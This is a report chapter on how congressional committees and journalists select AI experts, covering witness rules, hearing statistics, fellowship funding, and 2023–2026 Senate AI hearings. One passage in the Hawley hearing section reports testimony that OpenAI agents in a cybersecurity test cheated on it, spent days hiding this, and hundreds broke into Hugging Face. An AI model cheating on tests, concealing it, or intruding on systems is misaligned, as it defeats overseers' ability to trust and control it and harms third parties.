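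The aide could instead keep LeCun and Bengio, publish their ties, and ask each to answer the other's written argument. Coxon could describe what he saw at Anthropic, and the committee could send Amodei factual questions in writing. That would leave two seats for people who have studied misbehaving models but neither own shares in a laboratory nor run an organisation devoted to the danger. At least one of them should doubt that the danger is severe, because LeCun is the only sceptic on the list and his company gives the committee a reason to discount his view.

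## How legislatures choose witnesses

In the US Congress, aides propose witnesses but the committee's chair decides who testifies, so an aide can carefully plan a panel of five and see none of them chosen. The chair is a politician with their own aims for the hearing.

### From a list of names to a hearing

Committee staff begin by identifying possible witnesses and often interviewing them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026). Subject knowledge matters most at this step because staff can't propose experts they haven't heard of. Staff also take suggestions. A Senate checklist from the Congressional Research Service (2026) advises them to select witnesses together with committee leaders, executive branch officials and "issue leaders", a term that could include both industry lobbyists and scientists.

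The committee chair has the final say on witnesses, though other members of the majority party may recommend people, as the political scientists Pamela Ban, Ju Yeon Park and Hye Young You explain in *How Are Politicians Informed?* (2022). Committees generally try to hear a range of views, but they may invite witnesses from one side only.

Since the 1970s, a majority of the minority party's members on a House committee have been able to demand at least one day of testimony from witnesses they choose, and the Senate has a similar rule for every committee except Appropriations. The Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2025) calls the House rule a "backstop", because members rarely invoke it. Usually the two parties' staff negotiate, and the majority invites some of the minority's witnesses. When the minority does invoke the rule, the chair sets the date and decides whether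 its witnesses appear singly or together, and the committee's majority judges whether their testimony is relevant. If neither party wants to hear from a researcher who holds a minority view among experts, the rule doesn't require anyone to invite one.

The chair then usually sends each witness a formal letter. In the House, the letter can specify which aspects of the subject the witness should address, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2015). An aide could use the letter to ask a model tester about the test and leave questions about hospital networks for another witness.

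The normal timetable leaves little time to check testimony. Senate rules require most witnesses to submit written testimony only one day before they appear. According to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025), House committees must normally announce a hearing a week ahead and, if practicable, publish written statements 24 hours before the witness speaks. An aide who wants rival experts to answer each other's written arguments would therefore need to set a much earlier deadline in the invitation letter.

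People can decline an invitation to testify, though most accept because a hearing publicises their views. If someone refuses, the committee can issue a subpoena, an order to appear or to hand over documents. Many House chairs can do this alone, but only the full House can authorise enforcement, according to Covington's *Congressional Investigations and the Rules of the 119th Congress* (2025). Committees mostly use subpoenas in investigations. Subpoenas seem poorly suited to getting a virologist's considered judgement, though they might be the only way to get a company's test records.

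The committee also chooses the order of speakers. It can seat people who disagree on the same panel so they can respond to each other, or place a celebrity where they will draw media attention. An expert chosen to testify may still get few questions.

### Who has testified

Ban and colleagues collected the names and affiliations of 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 congressional hearings between 1960 and 2018. They sorted the 732,021 witnesses with a known affiliation into 18 types:

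| Affiliation | Share of witnesses |
|---|---|
| Federal agencies | 24.98% |
| State and local government | 10.56% |
| Congress and its support agencies | 9.81% |
| Membership associations, such as veterans' groups | 9.44% |
| Corporations | 8.85% |
| Think tanks and universities | 8.45% |
| Non-profits | 7.52% |
| Trade associations | 6.48% |
| Labour unions | 2.29% |
| Nine other types | 11.63% |

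Corporations and trade associations together supplied nearly twice as many witnesses as think tanks and universities, and federal agencies supplied about three times as many. But an affiliation is only a rough guide to what someone knows. In the table, a government virologist counts as a federal official and a scientist at an AI laboratory as a corporate witness. Professors and think-tank staff share one category, although their funding and training can differ greatly.

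The figures cover every subject Congress dealt with and end four years before ChatGPT was released, so they show the general habits of committees rather than who speaks about AI. The number of witnesses also fell over time. House committees heard 29,665 in the two years from 1977, and by the end of the period Congress heard about a fifth as many witnesses as at its peak, though the records for the last two years are incomplete.

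Ban and colleagues measured how much different witnesses contribute in "analytical" information, meaning claims about a policy that evidence could disprove, as opposed to anecdotes and personal experience. Using House transcripts from 1997 to 2016, they calculated what proportion of each witness's words came from a list of 134 word stems, such as those of "data", "cost" and "percent". Federal officials and witnesses from think tanks and universities scored highest, and private citizens and religious representatives lowest. In testimony of average length, about 1,900 words, an official would use roughly 32 more of the listed words than a citizen.

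The measure is crude. Two research assistants compared pairs of passages and chose the more analytical one in each, and scores based on their choices had a respectable correlation of 0.6 with the word counts. But one of the highest-scoring statements in the transcripts was "Well, when you say higher costs, higher costs overall or higher costs". The word list also includes "risk" and "test", so almost anyone talking about AI risk would score well, whether or not they were right.

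### When committees look for analysis

Committees are more likely to invite analytical witnesses before a bill exists. Ban and colleagues compared about 31,000 House hearings, adjusting for committee, subject and period. The share of witnesses who were federal officials was 7.6 percentage points lower at hearings on a specific bill than at exploratory hearings, and the share from think tanks and universities was 1.9 points lower. The share from membership associations was 3.1 points higher, and the share from trade associations was 1.9 points higher. The largest increase, 6.2 points, was in witnesses from Congress and its agencies.

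Ban and colleagues think that chairs are freer to learn when they have no public position to defend. Once there is a bill, they suggest, the committee wants to find out who will support it and to show that support to others. The figures fit this account but don't show chairs' motives, and a bill also gives the groups it affects a reason to ask to testify. The aide would therefore do better to suggest the virologist before the chair has sponsored a bill. Corporations' share was also 1.6 percentage points larger at exploratory hearings, so early hearings aren't necessarily more independent.

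Federal officials also made up a smaller share of witnesses when the president's party did not control the House, falling by 2.6 percentage points from an average of about 35%. Think tanks and universities gained about 2 points, and witnesses from Congress about 1. The drop in officials was larger on subjects that the president had emphasised in State of the Union addresses. An official who tests AI models for the government could therefore lose the chance to testify because of an election result, even if the official's expertise had not changed.

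This estimate depends mainly on three presidencies, so it rests on less evidence than readers might expect from the number of hearings. Ban and colleagues compared hearings within each presidency, to avoid confusing the effect of divided government with other differences between presidents. Only Bill Clinton, George W. Bush and Barack Obama faced both a House controlled by their own party and one controlled by the other party during the years studied.

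Polarisation within a committee may also affect what its witnesses say. In *Hearings on the Hill*, the book that followed the paper, Ban and colleagues report that testimony became less analytical as the ideological gap within a committee grew, and more analytical when more members attended and spoke.

### The closure of the Office of Technology Assessment

Committees also need staff who can find experts. From 1972 Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which studied new technologies at the request of committees. Its staff also helped committees understand scientific research and weigh competing expert opinions. In 1995 a new Republican majority in the House, which had promised to shrink the government, ended the office's funding.

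Committees that had lost their in-house experts could plausibly have called more outside experts to compensate, or fewer because they no longer had anyone who knew whom to call.

Ban and colleagues tested this with a method called difference-in-differences, comparing committees that had used the OTA heavily with the others. Between 1990 and 1995, the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space, and Technology requested 55 reports, while the Small Business Committee requested one. If losing the OTA mattered, witness lists should have changed more for the two heavy users than for the other committees. For example, if the share of research witnesses fell by 3 percentage points for the heavy users and rose by 1 point for the others, the estimated effect would be a fall of 4 points.

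The table gives the estimates for witnesses from think tanks and universities. Each figure is the gap between the two heavy users and the other committees, relative to the gap in 1987–88.

| Years | Change in the gap, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1989–90 | +0.1 | −1.2 to 1.3 |
| 1991–92 | +0.4 | −3.5 to 4.3 |
| 1993–94 | +0.6 | −1.5 to 2.8 |
| 1995–96 | −4.6 | −6.0 to −3.2 |
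| 1997–98 | −1.7 | −3.4 to −0.1 |
| 1999–2000 | −3.7 | −5.7 to −1.7 |

Before the closure, research witnesses averaged 7.3% of all witnesses, so even the smallest later fall was about a quarter of that average. The heavy users also heard about two fewer witnesses per hearing in 1995–96, but that difference faded.

Two features of the comparison suggest that closing the OTA caused the fall. The heavy users and the other committees had followed similar trends for six years before 1995, so the fall doesn't look like the continuation of an older trend. Anything that affected all committees equally, such as a general loss of interest in academics under the new majority, would not explain the difference between the two groups. Party leaders also closed the OTA as part of a wider programme of cuts, apparently not because of whom those two committees wanted to hear.

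The main weakness is that only two committees were heavy users, and both got new Republican chairs in 1995. If those chairs happened to want fewer academics than other new chairs did, the result would look the same. With so few affected committees, the confidence intervals are probably also too narrow.

Congress cut staff across all committees at the same time, but the cuts may have hurt most where the work was most technical. The comparison can't separate that effect from the effect of losing the OTA. Ban and colleagues suggest that the staff cuts may explain why the two committees didn't replace the lost expertise.

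They also counted witnesses' affiliations, not their technical skill. If a committee replaced an engineering professor with a company's chief engineer, the count of research witnesses would fall by one, though the committee might have learned just as much.

Even so, the result suggests that a committee with no expertise of its own won't simply borrow it from outside. Someone on the staff has to know enough to find the right outsider. For AI risk, that person probably needs interactional expertise, enough to read a machine-learning professor's publications and notice that none of them is about the committee's question.

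### Fellows and the people who pay them

Fellowship programmes now supply some of this knowledge. An outside organisation selects people with technical backgrounds, trains them in policy and pays them to work in a congressional office for a year or two. Fellows can suggest names, interview candidates and draft members' questions. They also know some researchers better than others and may call former colleagues. There appears to be no study of how fellows have changed witness lists, so the OTA comparison is the closest evidence.

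In October 2023 Politico reported that the funder Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks (summarised in Lazzaro 2023, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*). Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading the Senate's work on AI with the majority leader, each had a fellow working on AI or a related subject. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Critics called this a conflict of interest and feared that the fellows would draw Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules on present harms that would constrain AI companies now.

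Lazzaro describes the influence as covert, which seems too strong. Open Philanthropy had publicly named its first 15 fellows and said that some were going to congressional offices. Still, someone watching a hearing would have no reason to know that a donor was paying one of the people who had planned it. The arrangement was legal, and Lazzaro cites a 1970 law that lets non-profits cover fellows' salaries.

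Remco Zwetsloot runs the Horizon Institute for Public Service, the non-profit that took over the programme. He answered the criticism in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). He said that Horizon takes no policy positions and refuses money from donors who want particular policy outcomes, and that fellows and offices choose each other and set their own agenda. Some fellows worked on present harms, such as by auditing AI tools for fairness. Zwetsloot also said that former employees of AI companies can be quite critical of those companies.

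This is a good answer to the charge that donors tell fellows what to think, but it is less convincing about selection. A donor who fears a catastrophe doesn't need to give instructions if the programme attracts people who already share that fear and know the same researchers. An office can ask for a different fellow, but only from among those the programme has accepted.

But removing the fellows wouldn't make the process neutral. An office with no technical staff would still get plenty of suggestions for witnesses, many of them from companies. Lazzaro reports that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent organisation.

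The programme was still recruiting in July 2026. Binghamton University's recruitment notice from that month, *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), lists the Senate Commerce Committee among past placements. It also reports that more than 90% of former fellows moved into full-time policy and government jobs. The programme's influence on Congress may therefore outlast the placements. An undated notice from Rutgers lists salaries of $78,000 to more than $190,000, compared with a base salary of $105,000 for most fellows in 2023.

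Horizon now depends less on its first funder. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants from 11 organisations between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Open Philanthropy's main donors, gave $11.8 million, or 39%. The next two on the list, National Philanthropic Trust and Silicon Valley Community Foundation, gave $14 million between them. Both largely pass on money from other donors, who don't have to be named in public filings, so outsiders can't easily tell where nearly half of the total came from.

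A researcher could measure the fellows' effect by comparing how witness lists changed in committees that gained a fellow with how they changed in committees that had none. The comparison would be weaker than the one for the OTA, because offices choose to take fellows, and a senator who already worries about catastrophe may be more likely to want one. In the meantime, the aide can list who suggested each witness and how the two know each other, and show the list to the chair.

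Zwetsloot accepts that fellowships are not a long-term solution and that the government needs this expertise permanently in-house. When a fellow leaves after a year, the office loses much of what it has learned about whom to call.

### Open calls in the British Parliament

Select committees in Britain's House of Commons, which scrutinise government departments, find many of their experts through open calls for evidence. A committee usually begins an inquiry by publishing its questions and inviting anyone to respond in writing. A hospital engineer unknown to the staff can send in a submission, and the committee may publish it and ask the engineer to speak. In Congress, by contrast, nobody can testify without an invitation.

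Select committees can also appoint specialist advisers, often academics, who work part-time on an inquiry. Advisers can suggest witnesses, draft questions and help members interpret the answers. Parliament's permanent Office of Science and Technology also briefs members and committees on research.

Members can still disregard this knowledge, since they choose both the advisers and the witnesses who give evidence in person. Party leaders have limited control over the choice, because the parties share out the committee chairs and the whole House elects most chairs by secret ballot. But a committee that appoints an adviser from one school of thought may hear mainly from that school.

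Open calls also favour people with time to answer them. A company with a policy department can respond to every inquiry, while a practising virologist may not notice that one has opened. Ban and colleagues counted only witnesses before Congress, so we can't tell from their figures whether the British system draws on a wider range of people. An American committee could try an open call with little effort by publishing its questions before staff list possible witnesses, but its staff would have to recognise the good answers.

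## What hearings on AI heard, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, senators have filled some expert panels on AI mostly with company executives and others mostly with people who fear that those companies will lose control of their products.

A Senate Judiciary subcommittee held the longest series so far, six "Oversight of AI" hearings in 2023 and 2024. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley was its senior Republican. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied all six hearings to find out how participants described AI and which kinds of regulation their descriptions made seem reasonable. The hearings included about 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. Leach labelled each witness by affiliation, then grouped passages of one to six lines into themes.

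### Who testified

Leach writes in the abstract that participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry". Whether the labels in the paper's appendix support this depends on whom one counts:

| Who counts as industry | Witnesses | Share of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| People with only a current technology-industry label | 8 | 38% |
| Also people with a second current label, such as academia | 11 | 52% |
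| Also former industry staff | 13 | 62% |

The paper's text gives a different figure, ten of sixteen, and cites the same appendix. The appendix lists 21 names, and because each hearing had three or four witnesses, no combination of whole hearings adds up to sixteen. The figure may be left over from an earlier draft. Ten of sixteen is 63%, close to the broadest count.

The broadest count includes people who wanted to restrain the companies. William Saunders had left OpenAI by the time he testified, and Yoshua Bengio, whom Leach labels as both academia and industry, had signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development. The narrowest count seems a fairer measure of who spoke for the industry, and it isn't a majority.

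Leach's description fits the first three hearings much better than the later ones. The first three dealt with general rules for AI, and five of their nine witnesses had only an industry label. Counting Bengio and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor whom Leach also labels as both, brings the total to seven. The later hearings covered journalism, election deepfakes and the views of insiders, and three of their twelve witnesses had only an industry label.

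None of the 21 witnesses appeared as a security practitioner, a virologist or a clinician. Leach labels one witness, Margaret Mitchell, as an AI ethics researcher. The only government official was New Hampshire's secretary of state, although federal agencies have supplied about a quarter of all witnesses at congressional hearings since 1960. The subcommittee invited people from the affected field when the subject was journalism or elections, but not when it was biological risk, which became the main topic of its second hearing.

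### Did senators adopt the companies' story?

Leach found three recurring narratives. The first was that AI will bring enormous benefits, and the second was that its development is inevitable. The third, which Leach calls AI nationalism, was that American companies must stay ahead so that American values prevail over China's. Leach argues that industry witnesses promoted these ideas and that senators adopted them, often without the caveats. For example, Sam Altman of OpenAI said at the first hearing that AI might one day help cure cancer, but that current systems couldn't. At the next hearing, two months later, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

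Some of Leach's other examples are in the wrong order. William Dally, chief scientist of the chip company Nvidia, said the AI genie was already out of the bottle, and Leach notes that Senator Cory Booker used the same metaphor. But Booker used it at the first hearing, four months before Dally testified at the third. Leach also quotes Senator Chris Coons, who wanted AI to strengthen democracy and open markets, as an example of a senator taking up ideas the industry had laid out. Coons said this at the first hearing too, but the Dally statement Leach quotes just before it must come from the third. Booker and Coons could have got these ideas from Altman or the news, or had them already.

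The three narratives also leave out much of what people said. At the July 2023 hearing, Blumenthal told the witnesses that the word he kept hearing about AI was "scary", and called for a new regulatory agency and licences for high-risk development. In written testimony for the same hearing, Anthropic's Dario Amodei accepted that strict safety tests might cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development" and that the slowdown might be necessary. Neither statement fits the claim that companies had persuaded senators that limits were futile.

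Leach picked representative quotations and did not count how often senators repeated or rejected each narrative. The study therefore shows that some senators and executives talked about AI in similar ways, but not who influenced whom. Leach also assumes that AI will never live up to the industry's promises, an assumption that has become much harder to defend since the hearings.

### A biological claim without a biologist

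The subcommittee's July 2023 witnesses were Amodei, Bengio and Stuart Russell. Amodei trained in biophysics but testified as the head of an AI company. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, told the senators that some steps in using biology to cause harm require knowledge that people can't find on Google or in textbooks. He said that current models could supply some of this knowledge, though unreliably, and that without safeguards, models two or three years later might supply all of it.

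He based this on a six-month study Anthropic had done with unnamed "world-class biosecurity experts", and on extrapolating from the recent pace of progress. He described the study only in outline and offered senators a private briefing. He had good reason to keep the details secret, but doing so left the subcommittee with a company's summary of the experts' work. Bengio and Russell, both computer scientists, were no better able than the senators to check the biology.

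The claim still had an immediate effect on what Blumenthal said. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) shows him repeating parts of Amodei's written testimony before Amodei had spoken. Amodei had written that the power of an AI system depends roughly on the number of chips, their speed and the effectiveness of the algorithms. Blumenthal listed the same three factors in the same order to explain why the danger was approaching so fast. He changed Amodei's "2-3 years" to two years and added that it might be less. Amodei also simplified the claim when he spoke, leaving out the condition about safeguards.

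Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* reported concern in both parties. Sen. Josh Hawley seems to have been more interested in other subjects. According to his office's summary, *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he asked about large technology companies' role in smaller AI firms, supply chains and the offshoring of jobs.

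Biosecurity specialists spoke to senators later that year. In November a Senate health subcommittee asked Inglesby, who runs a centre that works on pandemic preparedness, how to guard against the potential harms of AI. In December Rocco Casagrande, whose company Gryphon Scientific had tested models for Anthropic, spoke at one of the AI Insight Forums, closed meetings that the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, held for senators and invited experts. The first forum took place the day after the Judiciary subcommittee's third hearing, according to Miller (2023), in *Transcript*. The public can read Casagrande's written statement, but not what senators asked him or how he replied.

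*Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD* (2023) probably describes the same study Amodei described, and largely supports him. Gryphon's staff asked models several dozen questions about the steps in making and using a biological weapon, repeating each question at least ten times because a model's answers can vary. The models made many mistakes but answered almost every question correctly at least some of the time. Older versions did significantly worse, which is some evidence for Amodei's forecast.

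But Casagrande also said the study could not show whether a model helped more than a search engine or a library. In a small experiment with RAND, teams had planned an attack on paper, some with a model and some with only the internet. The teams with a model planned the operational side significantly better, but the two groups did not differ significantly on the science. Casagrande called the lack of large experiments "a major shortcoming". Gryphon worked for several AI developers, so he was not independent of the industry. Even so, he gave senators more reasons for caution than the executive who had summarised his work, though some of the results may have come too late for the July hearing.

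President Biden's executive order on AI, later in 2023, covered biological risks, but President Trump revoked Biden's orders on AI safety on his first day in office, according to Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat*. Amodei's proposal for compulsory testing of new models has lasted better than his main example, biological risk. Hawley and Blumenthal later sponsored a bill under which the Department of Energy would test advanced AI. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) lists some of the incidents the bill is meant to address, including loss of control, weaponisation by foreign adversaries and the erosion of civil liberties. Weaponisation could include biology, but the list doesn't mention it.

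The two to three years in Amodei's forecast ended in July 2026. By then models had outscored virologists on a written test, but a laboratory trial had found no clear benefit to novices from using them. None of the 2026 panels described below included a biologist who could explain these results to senators.

### Three panels in 2026

Two Senate hearings and a private briefing in 2026 show how much depends on who does the inviting.

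| Session | Speakers | Fields | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce subcommittee hearing, "Less Hype, More Help", 3 March | Demetri Giannikopoulos (Rad AI), Damion Shelton (Agility Robotics), Brittany Ng (Siemens), Mark Muro (Brookings Institution) | Three from industry, one policy researcher | Benefits of AI, access to government data, research funding |
| Bernie Sanders's private briefing, 16 September | Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark, Ajeya Cotra | Machine learning and AI safety | The Hugging Face hack, dangers to humanity |
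| Josh Hawley's hearing, "Rogue AI", 30 September | Chris Painter (METR), Marius Hobbhahn (Apollo Research), Paul Ohm (Georgetown University), Kurt Gaudette (Dragos), Daniel Kokotajlo (AI Futures Project) | Three from AI safety, one lawyer, one security practitioner | Legal liability, independent testing, transparency |

The title of the March hearing implied that fears about AI were exaggerated. According to Legis1, a political news and data service, the subcommittee's chair, Ted Budd, asked all four witnesses whether they would benefit from government data in a form AI could use. Ng reported that industrial AI had halved machine downtime, and asked lawmakers to treat it differently from consumer AI. Muro was the least optimistic, but mainly because the government had missed its goal of doubling AI research funding. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which wanted formal safety standards,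 had no witness and sent written comments.

This was a sensible panel to teach senators how factories and hospitals might use AI, but none of its members studied severe risks, so they could not have told senators whether those risks were hype.

Sanders's briefing on what he called the "extraordinary dangers" of AI had the opposite problem. Nobody on the list of speakers was known for doubting the danger, and Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, noted that nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak. Of those listed, Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for greater caution, and Hinton was already well known for his warnings. Cotra, an independent researcher, had investigated how OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, so at least one speaker knew the evidence at first hand. Because this was a private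 briefing rather than a hearing, the minority party had no right to call its own witnesses, and there is no public transcript.

Afterwards Tegmark called for an "FDA for AI", modelled on the American drug regulator (Cirrone, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*, 2026). A week after the briefing, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented a bill to ban artificial superintelligence and create a federal agency for advanced AI (PBS News, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026).

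### Hawley's five witnesses

Hawley's hearing had the widest range of expertise of the three. Painter, whose organisation METR had investigated the hack, testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity test (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, and about 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face. They had found ways to cheat on the test and then spent days trying to hide it.

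Gaudette, from a company that protects industrial systems, could describe how attackers were using AI outside the laboratory. He told senators that AI was saving attackers time and letting less skilled people try, though it was not necessarily inventing new ways to attack such systems. At a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, an AI system had steered an attacker towards the network that runs the equipment and tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Gaudette was better placed than the other witnesses to explain that such a simple precaution could still work, and that many small American utilities lack the staff to monitor their own networks.

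The witnesses' proposals followed their fields fairly closely. Gaudette asked for better information-sharing and a clear federal contact for utilities under attack. Hobbhahn, who studies deception by AI models, wanted independent researchers to test models inside companies throughout development, with the same access as employees. Ohm, a law professor, suggested letting victims sue under the federal computer-crime law, according to LaCasse in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*.

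Kokotajlo asked for much more transparency and for companies to use less of their computing power to automate AI research. His testimony, published online as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of their computing power for AI research and development, and suggested 10% as an example of a lower share. Both companies would probably have disputed the figure or its consequences, but neither had a witness on the panel.

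Hawley had invited Altman, who declined. OpenAI told Roll Call that the invitation had arrived on the Friday before the Wednesday hearing. That is very little time for a chief executive to prepare, but the company could have sent someone else. Kokotajlo testified that OpenAI had let METR investigate only one of several incidents and had given it six days on its premises. A witness from OpenAI could have answered questions about the other incidents.

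But OpenAI also said it had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks. The day before the hearing, Trump and the Speaker of the House met privately with AI executives. Earlier that month, Gold and Wu (2026) had reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was the strongest supporter of talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups worried that the talks would let the industry police itself. A count of witnesses, like the one from Leach's appendix, misses this access.

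The panel also had no China specialist, although senators argued about China at length. Rick Scott and Joni Ernst warned against falling behind, and Ernst said that China would not pause if America did. Ruben Gallego doubted that a government which tightly restricts the internet would let AI agents operate unchecked. Whether the United States can safely slow down depends heavily on which of them is right, and none of the five witnesses had the background to settle that.

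A House hearing on 4 June had covered similar topics with different witnesses. The House Homeland Security Committee's *The AI Security Landscape* lists Sandra Joyce of Google's threat intelligence group, Jack Cable of Corridor Security, Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum and Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for digital rights. That panel was stronger on how attackers and defenders work and included a civil-liberties advocate, but it had no counterpart to Painter or Hobbhahn, so combining the two lists would have made a better panel than either.

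Party doesn't explain these choices very well. Budd and Hawley are both Republicans, but Hawley's witnesses had far more in common with those of Sanders, a left-wing independent, than with Budd's.

### Did witnesses persuade senators, or did senators choose witnesses who agreed?

Hawley seems to have made up his mind before his witnesses spoke. On 10 September he called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*), and the day before the hearing he announced a bill that would make AI companies liable for reckless design. He had already told the Judiciary subcommittee in July 2023 that Americans needed to be able to take AI companies to court, though his main worry then was the power of a few large companies, and by 2026 it was rogue agents.

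Sanders and Budd both appear to have taken positions in advance. Sanders described the dangers as extraordinary when he announced his briefing, and his bill followed so soon afterwards that his staff had probably already written most of it. Six months before "Less Hype, More Help", Budd held a hearing in September 2025 that included a warning against "needless overregulation".

Some evidence also suggests that witnesses persuade senators. Blumenthal's three factors almost certainly came from Amodei's testimony. Blumenthal also told the July 2023 hearing that he and Hawley had introduced a bill "based on that feedback" from earlier panels. The bill would deny AI companies the protection of Section 230, a law that shields social media companies from many lawsuits. His remark is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a chair has reasons to be polite to witnesses and the bill already suited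 Hawley's views. Witnesses probably supply arguments, numbers and details of bills more often than they change a senator's general outlook.

An event can also change senators' views and the witness list. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) shows that other lawmakers were demanding answers about the Hugging Face hack weeks before Hawley's hearing. The hack gave Hawley a reason to hold a hearing and made Painter an obvious witness. It may also partly explain why the two September sessions, held after the hack, differed from Budd's hearing, held before it.

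Nor does a bill that predates a hearing rule out influence by its witnesses. Staff often interview people weeks in advance, and members may have read a witness's work for years. Better evidence could come from several places:

- **Changes to a bill.** Hawley's plan would hold developers liable for recklessness. Ohm asked Congress to consider strict liability when AI agents kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure, which would make developers pay even if they had been careful. If strict liability appears in the bill after the hearing and was missing from earlier drafts, Ohm is a likely cause.
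- **Members who missed the hearing.** A researcher could use the same method as the study of the Office of Technology Assessment's closure, and check whether members who attended started mentioning a claim more than absent members of the same subcommittee did. Members choose whether to attend, so the comparison would work best for those kept away by a vote or a late flight.
- **Distinctive wording.** A researcher could search members' speeches for phrases that first appeared in written testimony. Amodei's three factors would pass this test, but a common metaphor such as the genie would not.
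- **Records of who suggested each witness, and when.** If a chair's staff had drafted the bill before contacting anyone, and then invited only people who supported it, selection would be the better explanation.

The aide is one of the few people who could preserve that last kind of evidence, by keeping a dated copy of the chair's draft bill and a list of everyone the staff considered, invited or not.

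## How journalists choose sources, and what their choices did to coverage

A congressional aide usually has at least a week to find a witness, but a reporter covering the same news may have only an afternoon. Sourcing, a journalist's choice of whom to consult, quote and describe as an expert, therefore depends heavily on who replies in time. Readers see only the people who appear in the article, so they can't tell whether the reporter tried to reach ten virologists or none.

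### Finding an expert by five o'clock

A company's press office is often the quickest way for a journalist to find a source. One British technology journalist estimated receiving at least one email mentioning AI every day, according to the Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* (2019). Some of the journalists its researchers interviewed strongly denied writing stories from press releases, while others regularly wrote them that way. A press office can find someone who has worked on an unreleased model, which a university usually can't. But it will offer an employee who puts the company's case well, and it contacts journalists when the company has something to announce, so the company influences both what the story is about and who is quoted.

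Reporters also look for people whom other journalists have already quoted. This is sensible, because someone who gave a clear quote last month will probably give another. One interviewee admitted that journalists who find a good talker "stick to them for maybe too long". A tabloid reporter described rewriting quotes from other outlets' articles without doing a new interview. Several articles may therefore repeat one opinion from a single conversation, and a reader might mistake them for separate endorsements of the source.

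Choosing sources by academic prominence favours machine-learning professors, because theirs are the prizes and citations people associate with AI. A reporter asking about hospital networks can easily end up interviewing a famous computer scientist who has never worked on one. Reporters who look for sources on social media tend to find people who post firm opinions within minutes. They can also find a security practitioner who has no press office, but they miss government specialists, employees who need permission to speak, and the biosecurity experts who prefer to keep quiet.

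The Science Media Centre in London, a press office for science as a whole, keeps a list of scientists willing to talk to journalists and sends newsrooms their comments when a big story breaks. This helps reporters reach specialists with no public profile, but it favours those who can write a usable comment within hours. Many newsrooms also receive the same comments, so many outlets can end up quoting the same few scientists. The centre's staff have to decide which field a story belongs to, which is easy for a new virus but much harder for a chatbot that gives advice about viruses, because that story involves both AI and virology.

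### Whom reporters have quoted

*An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen and Nielsen, 2018) analysed eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream British outlets. Industry supplied 33% of the sources and academics about 17%. Most of the articles started from an industry concern.

A year later the Reuters Institute studied which AI academics appeared in the news. Its researchers used Google Scholar to find the 150 most-cited AI academics in Britain and the 150 most-cited in the United States, then searched 114 news outlets for mentions of them between 1980 and September 2019. The ten most-mentioned academics in each country accounted for 77% of British mentions and 70% of American ones. More than half of the 300 had no mentions. Academics with ties to industry made up 16% of the sample but received 64.8% of the mentions. The researchers found no significant relationship between how often other researchers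 cited an academic and how often the news mentioned them.

In the researchers' statistical model, academics with industry ties received about 35 times as many mentions as those without in Britain and 21 times as many in the United States, though these estimates are very uncertain. The average number of mentions per person shows a smaller gap, roughly 8 times in Britain and 11 times in the United States. Both calculations depend on a few famous people, because twelve academics received 64% of the mentions and nine of them had strong industry ties. Companies were also hiring prominent academics at the time, so some may have been famous before they took the company job.

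Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, found that 67% of the people quoted in The New York Times's AI coverage from January to March 2024 worked in commercial technology. The other 33% included academics, officials and campaigners. Barakat doesn't give the number of articles, or separate people quoted for their expertise from people quoted because the story was about them. The second omission matters because a reporter covering a dispute inside OpenAI has to quote people there, whether or not they are good judges of AI.

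*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) found a more cautious tone than these figures might suggest. It examined 208 articles that The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal published between July 2021 and June 2022. Most contained no grand promises, and complaints that AI had fallen short of expectations were more common than hype. Benefits dominated in 46% of articles and costs in 37%, but nearly half the sample came from The Wall Street Journal, the most positive of the three. Weighting each newspaper equally would give about 42% for benefits and 40% for costs.

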